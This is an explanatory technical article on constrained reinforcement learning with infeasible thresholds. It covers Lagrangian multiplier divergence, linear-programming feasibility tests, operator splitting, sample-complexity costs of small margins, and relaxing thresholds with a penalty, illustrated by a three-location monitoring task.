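# Constrained reinforcement learning when the constraints cannot all be met

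## Constrained decision problems and what infeasibility does to them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward over a sequence of decisions. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires certain other long-run quantities to stay above or below fixed thresholds. In an example from *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a wireless network controller tries to maximise total throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. People often have to choose such thresholds before they know what the agent can achieve, and sometimes no behaviour can meet them all. The problem then has no solution, and the usual training methods fail in a way that can be predicted with a short calculation.

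### The Markov decision process with constraints

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

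V_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has further functions u_1, …, u_m of state and action, the utilities, each with a threshold b_i. Writing V_i(π) for the discounted value of u_i, the problem is to

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_i(π) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m.

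*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) uses this form. Much of the literature puts ceilings on costs instead. For instance, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) gives the agent a cost budget. The two forms are interchangeable. Setting u = −c and b = −c̄ turns a ceiling V_c(π) ≤ c̄ on a cost c into a floor V_u(π) ≥ b, since V_u(π) = −V_c(π). If a theorem requires utilities between 0 and 1, one can use u = 1 − c and b = 1/(1 − γ) − c̄ instead.

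Unlike an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, a CMDP in general needs a random one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which an agent moves between three locations, S0, S1 and S2. From S0 it must go to S1 or S2, and from either of those it can stay put or return to S0. It must spend at least a third of its time at S1 and at least a third at S2, and otherwise as much time as possible at S0. (These are long-run averages rather than discounted sums, which makes no difference to the argument.) Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time at each location. No deterministic policy can solve it, because an agent that starts at S0 and always takes the same action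 in the same state will only ever visit one of S1 and S2.

If both thresholds rise from one third to 0.6, the shares of time would have to add up to at least 1.2, so no policy can meet both. The constraints are jointly infeasible, although either alone would be easy to satisfy.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The value V_r(π) is not a concave function of the policy, which is awkward for optimisation, because a local improvement method has no guarantee of reaching the best policy. A change of variable removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy records how much discounted time the policy spends in each state-action pair:

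d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of d add up to 1. The reward value is then V_r(π) = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the value of each utility has the same form, so the objective and the constraints are linear in d.

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the conditions for finite MDPs. The entries must be non-negative, and the time spent in each state must equal the time that flows into it:

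Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Any d that satisfies these conditions belongs to some policy, and one recovers that policy by normalising within each state: π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_a d(s, a). (In a state that the agent never visits, the choice of action is arbitrary.) The flow conditions are linear too, so the whole CMDP is a linear program in d. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, start from the same program without the extra constraints and show that its dual has the familiar value functions of reinforcement learning as its variables.

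Any weighted average of two occupancy measures d and d′ is also an occupancy measure, and the corresponding policy's reward and utilities are the same weighted averages of the originals. The set of attainable combinations (V_r, V_1, …, V_m) is therefore convex, even when these values depend nonlinearly on π. Writing down the linear program requires knowing the transition probabilities, and Grontas and colleagues point out that its many constraints make it hard to solve even for small state and action spaces. Most learning algorithms use multipliers instead.

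### Multipliers as prices

The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the objective. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and the agent maximises

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + Σ_i λ_i (V_i(π) − b_i).

For fixed multipliers, the thresholds contribute only a constant, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with reward r + Σ_i λ_i u_i, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. The best attainable value, including that constant, is the dual function D(λ). A policy that meets the constraints makes every added term non-negative, so D(λ) is at least V*, the best reward attainable under the constraints. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this upper bound. D is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in λ, and it has only one variable per constraint.

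In general, an upper bound of this kind can be larger than the best reward attainable under the constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the two are equal for CMDPs with bounded rewards, provided that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. This condition is called Slater's condition, or strict feasibility, and the equality is called strong duality. The proof uses V*(ξ), the best reward attainable when each threshold b_i becomes b_i + ξ_i, so that a negative ξ_i loosens the constraint. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different shifts gives the occupancy measure of a policy that meets the averaged thresholds and earns the averaged reward, so V*(ξ) is concave. By a classical theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply strong duality.

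Strong duality also gives the multiplier its meaning. Let λ* solve the dual problem, and let π be any policy that meets the shifted thresholds. Then V_r(π) + Σ_i λ*_i ξ_i ≤ L(π, λ*) ≤ D(λ*) = V*(0), and so

V*(ξ) ≤ V*(0) − Σ_i λ*_i ξ_i.

Loosening constraint i by one unit (ξ_i = −1) can thus raise the reward by at most the multiplier λ*_i. For small changes, the gain per unit is exactly λ*_i wherever V* has a derivative.

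The multipliers are bounded if some policy π̄ exceeds every threshold by a margin of at least c > 0. In that case V* = D(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + c Σ_i λ*_i, so Σ_i λ*_i ≤ (V* − V_r(π̄)) / c. With γ = 0.99 the numerator is at most 100, so the multipliers sum to at most 20 when the margin is 5, and to at most 1,000 when it is 0.1. The guarantee weakens as the thresholds approach the limit of what is attainable. The same happens with the bound that Paternain and colleagues derive for neural-network policies, which can only approximate an arbitrary policy. There, the possible loss grows with the approximation error times the size of the multipliers for slightly tightened constraints. If the tightened constraints are infeasible, those multipliers are infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

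Strong duality can fail even when the constraints are comfortably feasible. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that this can happen when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must cope with the worst case. The worst case differs from policy to policy, so the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex. Knowing the optimal multipliers also does not always identify the right policy. In the three-location problem with thresholds of one third, the optimal multipliers are both 1. The combined reward is then 1 everywhere, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including one that stays at S1 forever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this example to show that no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out a policy that meets the constraints.

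### What happens when no policy qualifies

Training methods find the multipliers by adjusting them as they go. After each improvement of the policy, the algorithm compares the utilities with their thresholds and updates

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i − η (V_i(π) − b_i)),

where η > 0 is the step size. A constraint with slack gets cheaper and a violated one gets dearer. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, describes the multiplier as an accumulator of constraint violation, and calls this alternating scheme the canonical first-order approach for CMDPs. On a feasible problem the accumulation is useful. The price rises until the policy responds, and then it falls back. The policy may overshoot and oscillate around the threshold, a defect that Lu and colleagues set out to cure, but the prices stay in the neighbourhood of finite values.

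On an infeasible problem nothing ever calls a halt to the rise. Take a single constraint, and suppose that the best utility any policy can attain is b − δ, short of the threshold by a gap δ > 0. By convention V* = −∞, since there is no policy to take the maximum over. Every policy has V_u(π) − b ≤ −δ, and therefore

D(λ) ≤ max V_r − λδ,

which falls without limit as λ grows. The dual problem has no solution for the algorithm to find. The update shows the same thing step by step. Whatever the current policy is,

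λ_{k+1} = λ_k − η (V_u(π_k) − b) ≥ λ_k + ηδ,

so after k updates the multiplier is at least λ_0 + kηδ. Better policy learning does not help, because the inequality holds for every policy. Nor does a smaller step size; it only postpones the growth.

As λ grows, the reward has less influence on which policy is chosen. A policy that maximises V_r + λV_u must do at least as well on that sum as the policy with the highest utility, so its utility is within M/λ of the maximum, b − δ, where M = 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 60, a best attainable utility of 50 and η = 0.01, each update adds at least 0.1 to the multiplier. After 10,000 updates λ is at least 1,000, and the policy must come within 0.1 of the highest attainable utility, whatever the effect on reward. Suppose one policy has utility 49 and reward 80, and another has utility 50 and reward 5. Both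 fall well short of the threshold, and most people would choose the first, but the second has the higher V_r + λV_u once λ exceeds 75.

With several constraints, the multipliers need not all rise, but some weighted sum of them must. The attainable utilities form a convex set, and infeasibility means that this set does not intersect the region where every threshold is met. In a finite MDP, a hyperplane then separates the two, so there are non-negative weights w_i, summing to 1, and a gap δ > 0 such that Σ_i w_i (V_i(π) − b_i) ≤ −δ for every policy π. Each update therefore raises Σ_i w_i λ_i by at least ηδ, and at least one multiplier grows without bound.

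The three-location problem with both thresholds at 0.6 illustrates this. The agent's shares of time at S1 and S2 total at most 1, so the sum of the two multipliers rises by at least 0.2η per update. Once either multiplier exceeds 1, the site with the larger multiplier is worth more to the agent than S0, and the best response is to go there and stay. That site's multiplier then falls by 0.4η per update while the other's rises by 0.6η, until the agent switches sites. The agent then alternates between S1 and S2 and abandons S0, the location it was meant to favour. Ding and colleagues saw a similar result on a larger grid version of the task with deliberately infeasible thresholds, where a standard method that could not adjust the thresholds produced a policy that never monitored S0.

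In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) noted that a multiplier can grow very large while its constraint remains unmet, and that large swings in the objective destabilise many learning algorithms. They rescaled the objective into a weighted average, which keeps its overall size within bounds, and capped the multiplier. This steadies learning, but on an infeasible problem the multiplier climbs to its cap, so a number chosen for numerical convenience determines the trade-off between the reward and the constraint. Bohez and colleagues also saw multipliers grow at the start of training on constraints that the agent later learned to meet, so a growing multiplier does not by itself prove infeasibility, which requires a separate test.

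### Where impossible thresholds come from

Infeasible constraints can be hard to avoid because the people who set thresholds often lack the means to check them. Bohez and colleagues argue that stating a limit is easier than tuning a weight (an engineer can interpret a minimum walking speed but not a penalty coefficient). This ease is a large part of the appeal of CMDPs, but it does not make the limit attainable. Ding and colleagues call the initial thresholds "nominal" and treat their feasibility as unknown.

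Shared budgets are one source of infeasibility. Ding and colleagues describe a system in which each of m users earns rewards and consumes a resource, and total consumption must not exceed B. Each user gets an allowance c̄_i, which enters the CMDP as a threshold b_i = −c̄_i. Even if B is known, it must still be divided among the users, and a division that seems fair can leave one user with an allowance too small for any policy to stay within. Budgets also change over time, so an allocation that was feasible last month may no longer be.

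In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns rewards from people's judgements. A designer may want the agent to explore by maximising a measure of how much those judgements disagree, while keeping each preference reward above some minimum. Nobody knows the right minimum, people's preferences vary, and the levels that would satisfy each person separately may be impossible to reach together. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from product teams, in which a manager wants to raise one metric without another dropping by "approximately X%". The X is a guess, and there may be no simulator or offline evaluation to check it against.

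Even where a simulator exists, its constraints may be inaccurate. Robots usually train in simulation, where the safety constraints differ from those on the real machine, which are hard to model. Friction, delays and sensor noise can all reduce the margin, so that a limit with slack in the simulator has none on the hardware.

Limits can also be sensible individually but conflict in certain situations. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, consider a car that must keep its acceleration below a comfortable maximum and must also stop short of pedestrians. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). At 10 metres per second with 8 metres of free road, that is 6.25 metres per second squared, so if the acceleration limit is 4, no control input satisfies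 both requirements. They study imitation learning, in which a policy copies expert demonstrations, and their constraints apply at each moment rather than to long-run totals. The conflict is the same in reinforcement learning, though, and a designer would not find it by checking each limit separately.

### Hard and soft constraints

How serious an unmet threshold is depends on what the threshold is for. Calian and colleagues draw the usual distinction between hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint is a function together with a threshold that the function must respect at the solution. A soft constraint also has a function and a threshold, but a solution may violate it, in which case a specified rule adds a penalty to the objective. Their standard example of a soft constraint is a limit on energy use in a physical control system. Exceeding the limit is wasteful, but the system still does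 its job and may even move more smoothly. The requirement to brake for a pedestrian is clearly a hard constraint.

Whether a constraint is hard or soft depends on what the designer will tolerate, and an algorithm does not determine this. When the problem is infeasible, the standard method, Lagrangian relaxation, treats every constraint as hard, including those whose thresholds were guesses. It penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, which makes the constraints look soft, but it leaves the thresholds unchanged and keeps raising the multiplier on a violation for as long as the violation lasts. Fixing the multiplier in advance makes a constraint truly soft, but the designer must then tune weights, which constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

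Ding and colleagues propose keeping the constraints but relaxing their thresholds by an amount ξ, which the algorithm chooses together with the policy. The user specifies a penalty h(ξ) for departing from the nominal thresholds. The algorithm subtracts this penalty from the reward, so it relaxes a threshold only as far as the gain in reward justifies.

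## Testing whether the constraints can be met

Whether a set of thresholds is attainable depends on the transition probabilities, the utilities and the starting distribution, but not on the reward. A feasibility test can therefore ignore the agent's task and measure only how much utility the agent can obtain. What the test can prove depends on whether the user knows the transition probabilities.

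### A linear program for the largest margin

With a known model and a single constraint, feasibility can be tested by solving the linear program over occupancy measures with the utility in place of the reward. The optimal value is the largest utility any policy can attain, so a threshold is feasible exactly when it does not exceed that value. Ding and colleagues ran this test on a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a program with 100 variables and 20 flow conditions. The utilities lay between −1 and 1, so no policy could have collected more than 10, and the maximum found by the program was 5.56. They then set the threshold at 8, which gave them a problem with a known shortfall of 2.44 for testing their algorithms.

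Several constraints need one extra variable, t, for the margin:

maximise t over occupancy measures d and numbers t, subject to V_i ≥ b_i + t for i = 1, …, m.

If the optimal value t* is positive, the problem is strictly feasible and some policy exceeds every threshold by at least t*. If t* is zero, some policy meets all the thresholds, but none exceeds them all. If t* is negative, the thresholds are infeasible, and lowering them all by |t*| is the smallest uniform change that makes them attainable.

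When t* is negative, solving the dual of this program gives the non-negative weights w_i of the separating hyperplane described earlier, with a gap δ of |t*|. These weights are a proof of infeasibility that is easy to check by solving an ordinary MDP with reward Σ_i w_i u_i. If the MDP's best value is below Σ_i w_i b_i, no policy can meet all the thresholds, regardless of how the weights were found.

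### The monitoring task

The second experiment by Ding and colleagues is a discounted version of the three-location problem, small enough to solve by hand. As before, the agent must leave S0 after every visit but can stay at S1 or S2. It starts at each location with probability 1/3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each step at S0 earns a reward of 1, each step at S1 a utility of 1, and each step at S2 a utility of 1.2. The constraints are V_1 ≥ 7 and V_2 ≥ 9.

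The discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so the agent has 10 units of discounted time to divide among the locations. It collects the most at S1 by taking the shortest route there and staying. That yields 10 units if it starts at S1, 9 if it starts at S0, and 8.1 if it starts at S2 and has to pass through S0. The average is 9.03, which is above 7. By symmetry, the agent can also spend up to 9.03 units at S2, where they are worth 1.2 × 9.03 = 10.84. This is also above the threshold, so each constraint passes the test on its own.

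Together they require 7 units of time at S1 and 9/1.2 = 7.5 at S2, or 14.5 units where only 10 exist. In fact slightly fewer than 10 are available. An agent that starts at S0 must spend its first step there, which uses up 1/3 of a unit on average. Every policy therefore satisfies

V_1 + V_2/1.2 ≤ 9.67,

while the thresholds require 14.5. This inequality is a proof of infeasibility of the kind just described, with weights in the ratio 1.2 to 1.

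How far must the thresholds move? If the first falls by x_1 and the second by x_2, the inequality requires x_1 + x_2/1.2 ≥ 4.83. The pair with the smallest Euclidean norm √(x_1² + x_2²) is proportional to (1, 1/1.2), which gives

x_1 = 4.83 / (1 + 1/1.44) ≈ 2.85 and x_2 = x_1/1.2 ≈ 2.38.

The relaxation is ξ ≈ (−2.85, −2.38), which gives new thresholds of about 4.15 and 6.62. A policy attains them if it goes from S0 to S1 with probability 0.27 and to S2 otherwise, and stays at S1 or S2 once there. A uniform relaxation would have to lower both thresholds by 2.64.

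The smallest relaxation may not be a good one. This policy never returns to S0, the location the agent was supposed to favour, so it earns a reward there of only 1/3, the least any policy can earn. Feasibility doesn't require loosening the thresholds any further, so a user who wants more reward has to specify how heavily to penalise extra loosening.

### Splitting the dynamics from the constraints

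Linear programs become slow to solve as the state space grows. Grontas and colleagues timed the commercial solver Gurobi on random CMDPs with 10 actions and 10 linear constraints. With 5,000 states and dense transition matrices, Gurobi took 757 seconds on average, while their method took 10.6 seconds and came within about 3% of Gurobi's objective. With 100 states, Gurobi was faster. Like linear programming, their method needs a known model, but unlike linear programming, it still gives useful output when the constraints are infeasible.

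The method works with two sets of tables of numbers, each table having one entry per state-action pair. The set D contains the occupancy measures, which are the tables that the dynamics allow. The set C contains the tables that satisfy the constraints, whether or not any policy could produce them. A solution has to lie in both. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a general method for minimising a sum of two convex functions, handles the two sets separately. It keeps a working table w and repeats three updates:

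d ← the table in D that minimises (cost of d) + ‖d − w‖² / (2σ)

z ← the point of C closest to 2d − w

w ← w + z − d

Here the cost is the negative of the reward, and σ > 0 is a scaling parameter. The first update requires solving an MDP with a quadratic penalty. Grontas and colleagues do this with a variant of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. When the constraints are linear, the second update reduces to a small quadratic program with one variable per constraint.

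If C and D intersect, d and z converge to the same table, which is an optimal solution, and w also converges. If C and D are disjoint, d − z converges to a fixed non-zero table v, so w drifts by −v at every iteration and diverges, much as the multipliers do in primal-dual training. Grontas and colleagues show that v is the shortest displacement that moves C until it touches D, so its length measures how badly the constraints fail and its direction shows how to loosen them.

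The policy converges even when the constraints cannot all be met, whereas ordinary multiplier updates would keep changing the objective it is trained on. For linear constraints, which include all thresholds on discounted utilities, d converges to the occupancy measure with the highest reward among those that meet the displaced constraints.

The change in w can hover around one value for many iterations before it reaches its limit, so testing for infeasibility by the drift itself can mislead. Grontas and colleagues flag a problem as infeasible when successive tables d differ by less than a tolerance, set at one millionth in most of their experiments, and d still violates the constraints by more than an accepted amount. This rule is not conclusive, because very slow convergence on a feasible problem could also trigger it. A firmer check uses the table v. When C and D are disjoint, v defines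 a hyperplane that strictly separates them, and one can confirm this by solving an ordinary MDP with v as its cost.

Their example is a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where an agent must travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each move goes astray with probability 0.05, and the discount factor is 0.99. One constraint limits the discounted share of time spent on obstacles. The other limits the discounted share of time spent away from the destination, which is 1 if the agent never arrives and at least 0.396 even if it ignores the obstacles. With the time limit at 0.9, an obstacle limit of 0.0002 was feasible and a limit of 0.00002 was not. Under the policy returned in the infeasible case, the agent mostly just avoided obstacles, but it headed for the destination if it ended up nearby. When they also tightened the time limit to 0.6, the policy chose randomly between two plans,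 one that reached the destination by a path that was not safe enough and one that wandered around an empty part of the grid. This policy has the smallest violation by the method's measure, but a user might well prefer either plan to a random choice between them.

That measure is distance between occupancy measures, which differs from distance between thresholds. In the monitoring task, the method would divide the missing 4.83 units of time equally between S1 and S2, because each location has two actions and contributes equally to the distance. The policy would then miss the first threshold by 2.42 and the second by 1.2 × 2.42 = 2.90, compared with 2.85 and 2.38 for the smallest change in the thresholds. Neither distance is the only correct choice. Occupancy distance stays the same if the user expresses a utility in different units, but it depends on how the model lists the actions. Adding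 two duplicate actions at S2 would not change what the agent can do, but it would shift the division to 1.61 units at S1 and 3.22 at S2. So v is useful for diagnosis, but a user who cares about the thresholds themselves should measure the relaxation in threshold units.

### Testing without a model

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the natural test is to drop the reward and train on the constraints alone. For one constraint, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the utility as the reward. If the trained policy reaches the threshold, its performance shows that the constraint is feasible, up to the error in estimating its utility. If it falls short, a better policy may still exist, because the trained policy's utility is only a lower bound on the maximum that the linear program finds.

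With several constraints, training on each one separately is not enough, as the monitoring task shows. One can instead train on the weighted utility Σ_i w_i u_i, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and keep shifting weight towards the constraints that are furthest below their thresholds. This is a game between the policy and the weights, and because the attainable utilities form a convex set, its value is the margin t* that the linear program computes. The weights cannot diverge, since they always sum to 1, and a mixture of the policies found during training approaches the largest margin. In principle, the procedure bounds t* from both sides. Any policy's worst margin is at most t*, and for any fixed weights the best attainable value of Σ_i w_i (V_i − b_i) is at least t*. But computing the second bound relies on the learner finding the best policy for those weights.

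Many users will have only the logs of a standard training run. On an infeasible problem with one constraint, the violation levels off above zero while the multiplier keeps rising at a nearly constant rate. On a feasible problem, the multiplier may also rise steeply at first, but the violation keeps shrinking and the multiplier's growth slows.

Violation curves are harder to read when there are several constraints. In the monitoring task, the curves keep jumping because the policy keeps switching between S1 and S2, as in the undiscounted version, but their averages are steadier. The policy switches when λ_1 passes 1.2 λ_2, so the ratio of the multipliers settles at 1.2 to 1. The multipliers can keep this ratio in the long run only if the average shortfalls have the same ratio, which on the limit line V_1 + V_2/1.2 = 9.67 means shortfalls of 2.85 and 2.38. Averaging the violations in a standard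 run over a long enough window therefore gives the smallest relaxation in Euclidean norm. The ratio of the multipliers also gives the weights for the proof of infeasibility described above.

### When the thresholds are not to blame

A persistent violation may have causes other than the thresholds, and loosening a threshold is then the wrong response. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies an imperfectly trained policy and a badly designed constraint as two such causes. The paper's constraints must hold at every time step, while those of a CMDP must hold on average over a discounted future, but the first cause applies to both. In an emergency braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps soon broke the constraint used in training and later the real one. With the same thresholds, the policy stayed within the constraint throughout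 after 10,000 steps of training. A violation that is still shrinking, or that changes substantially with the random seed or step size, is therefore weak evidence that the constraints cannot all be met.

The second cause is a constraint that covers too few future steps, which is almost the opposite of a threshold set too high. Yang and colleagues distinguish the real constraint, which must hold forever, from the constraint the designer gives the optimiser, which may cover only the next few steps. If it covers too few, the controller drives into situations from which no action can keep it safe. In their braking task, this happened when the horizon was too short and stopped when it was long enough. They prove that, among constraints no stronger than the real one imposed at every future step, a weaker constraint leaves fewer situations in which the optimiser's problem stays solvable forever.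 Loosening the constraint would therefore make this kind of failure worse.

A third possibility is that a suitable policy exists but lies outside the class being searched. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, considers users who insist on deterministic policies, for instance because a self-driving car should not change lanes at random. For limits on expected cost, a linear program finds the best stochastic policy efficiently. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected. Finding any deterministic policy that meets the limits is also NP-hard when there are two or more constraints. With a single constraint, requiring a deterministic policy may lower the reward but cannot make a feasible constraint infeasible, because minimizing expected cost is an ordinary MDP, which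 always has a deterministic optimal policy.

With two constraints, searching only deterministic policies can make achievable thresholds look impossible to meet, as the undiscounted three-location problem showed. In the monitoring task, none of the eight deterministic policies meets both thresholds, even when they are relaxed to 4.15 and 6.62. The policy that goes from S0 to S1 and stays there collects utilities of 6.33 and 4.00, and the one that goes to S2 instead collects 3.33 and 7.60. A policy that chooses randomly between S1 and S2 at S0 can meet both thresholds, so a user who saw only the deterministic policies would loosen them more than necessary. Using a neural network that is too small to represent the required behaviour can lead to the same mistake.

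Finally, a CMDP can be feasible even if its constraints cannot be met from some starting states, because each constraint applies to an average over starting states. Suppose the monitoring task had only the first constraint, with its threshold raised to 9. The constraint would be feasible, since the best average is 9.03, but an agent that starts at S2 could never collect more than 8.1. If a policy meets every threshold from each starting state, however, the average meets them too. When a violation persists, computing the utilities separately for each starting state can show whether the shortfall comes from a few starts that the designer could exclude.

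Infeasible states matter even more for constraints that must hold at every step. Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the optimiser's current constraint from that state, and endlessly feasible if the problem also stays solvable at every later step, whichever of the currently admissible policies the agent follows. In their example, a car follows another under a constraint that requires only a positive gap at the next moment. At high speed, the car may satisfy this constraint now but be certain to crash later because its brakes are too weak. The earlier example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a braking limit of 4 metres per second squared can be read in the same way. The car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it is in an infeasible state with 8 metres of free road, but was not in one with 13 metres. A policy that slows down earlier may be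 a better remedy than changing either limit.

### Small margins need more data

Even a feasible problem becomes expensive to learn as its thresholds approach the limit of what is attainable. Let ζ be the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that does not know the transition probabilities and interacts with the environment in episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and one limit on total cost. They consider two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the optimal reward by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may fall short in reward by ε but must respect the limit exactly. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

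S A H³ / ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and

S A H⁵ / (ε² ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

The first figure matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint, so a constraint that tolerates small violations requires essentially no extra data. The second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². For episodes of H = 10 steps, this factor is 100 when the margin ζ is 1 and 10,000 when it is 0.1.

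The factor comes from the safety margin the learner must leave for its own errors. To be sure of respecting the limit, the algorithm aims for one that is tighter by Δ. This can reduce the reward by up to HΔ/ζ, so keeping the loss within ε/2 requires Δ to be at most ζε/(2H). The learner must then estimate costs to within about Δ, and replacing ε by Δ in the first formula gives the second. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm instead loosens the limit by ε/2. If the original problem has a solution, the loosened one has a margin of at least ε/2, so ζ drops out of the bound.

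A better algorithm could not avoid the dependence on ζ. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study long-run averages instead of episodes, with a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. Under strict feasibility, their algorithm also needs more samples by a factor of 1/ζ². They construct families of hard problems on which no algorithm of the kind they consider can do better, except by logarithmic factors.

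Neither strict guarantee can replace a feasibility test, because both algorithms take ζ, or a positive lower bound on it, as an input, and a user who does not know whether the thresholds are attainable cannot supply either. To tell a small positive margin from a small negative one, the learner must estimate the best attainable utility to within |ζ|, which by the first formula takes on the order of S A H³ / ζ² episodes. A threshold 0.1 above or below the limit of what is attainable therefore takes about 100 times as much data to classify as one that is 1 away.

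## Writing the relaxed problem, and why it has a solution

A user who cannot tell whether the thresholds are feasible can pose a problem that has a solution either way. Ding and colleagues do this by letting the optimiser change the thresholds and penalising the change. They devote most of the theory to showing that this problem is well behaved, which follows almost entirely from the concavity of one function, V*(ξ).

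### Shifting the thresholds

It helps to measure each utility from its threshold. Ding and colleagues define g_i = u_i − (1 − γ) b_i. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so subtracting (1 − γ) b_i at every step takes exactly b_i off the total, and V_gi(π) = V_i(π) − b_i. The nominal constraint is then V_gi(π) ≥ 0, and shifting its threshold by ξ_i gives V_gi(π) ≥ ξ_i. The optimal value function of the relaxation is

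V*(ξ) = max V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_gi(π) ≥ ξ_i for i = 1, …, m,

with V*(ξ) = −∞ if no policy qualifies. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, V_gi lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so Ding and colleagues restrict each ξ_i to that interval. They write Ξ for the set of shifts in this range that some policy can meet. Ξ is never empty, because every policy qualifies when each ξ_i is at its lower limit. It contains ξ = 0 exactly when the nominal constraints are feasible.

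For the monitoring task, V* has a simple formula. The agent has 10 units of discounted time. The shifted thresholds take up 7 + ξ_1 units at S1 and (9 + ξ_2)/1.2 units at S2, and the rest can go to S0, where each unit earns a reward of 1:

V*(ξ) = 10 − (7 + ξ_1) − (9 + ξ_2)/1.2 = −4.5 − ξ_1 − ξ_2/1.2.

The formula holds as long as its result lies between 1/3 and 4.91, the least and most time any policy spends at S0, and neither S1 nor S2 takes almost all of the remaining time. If the result is less than 1/3, the thresholds are still infeasible and V*(ξ) = −∞. This happens at ξ = 0, where the formula gives −4.5.

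V* is non-increasing in each ξ_i. Loosening a threshold keeps every feasible policy feasible and may make others feasible, so the best reward cannot fall.

Concavity is less obvious, because averaging two policies does not average their values. Suppose an agent starts at S1, stays with probability p at each step, and never returns after leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted time at S1 is 1/(1 − 0.9p). This is 1 for p = 0 and 10 for p = 1, but only 1.82 for p = 0.5, far below the average of the first two, 5.5. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures does give 5.5, and the policy with this averaged measure stays with probability 0.91.

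The proof therefore uses the averaging argument from the discussion of strong duality. Take two shifts ξ and ξ′ in Ξ, and average the occupancy measures of the best policies for them with weights θ and 1 − θ. The resulting policy π_θ satisfies

V_gi(π_θ) ≥ θξ_i + (1 − θ)ξ′_i for every i, and V_r(π_θ) = θV*(ξ) + (1 − θ)V*(ξ′).

By the first statement, π_θ meets the averaged thresholds, so Ξ is convex. The best policy for those thresholds earns at least as much as π_θ, and therefore

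V*(θξ + (1 − θ)ξ′) ≥ θV*(ξ) + (1 − θ)V*(ξ′).

If either shift is infeasible, the right-hand side is −∞ and the inequality holds trivially, as *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes in its version of the proof. Concavity means that as one threshold drops, each further unit of loosening raises the reward by no more than the unit before.

The argument depends on which policies the agent may use. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) adapts it to deterministic policies in continuous spaces by working with the set of value pairs that such policies attain. This approach fails in a finite problem like the monitoring task because deterministic policies attain only a few isolated combinations of values there.

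### Adding a cost of relaxation

Maximising V* alone would loosen every threshold until the constraints no longer mattered. Ding and colleagues therefore subtract a relaxation cost h(ξ), which is convex and continuously differentiable, equals zero at ξ = 0, and does not decrease as thresholds are loosened. The joint problem is to

maximise V_r(π) − h(ξ) over policies π and relaxations ξ in Ξ, subject to V_gi(π) ≥ ξ_i for i = 1, …, m.

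The relaxation adds only m numbers to the optimisation and leaves the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities unchanged. The user does not have to know Ξ in advance, because the constraints exclude any shift that no policy can meet.

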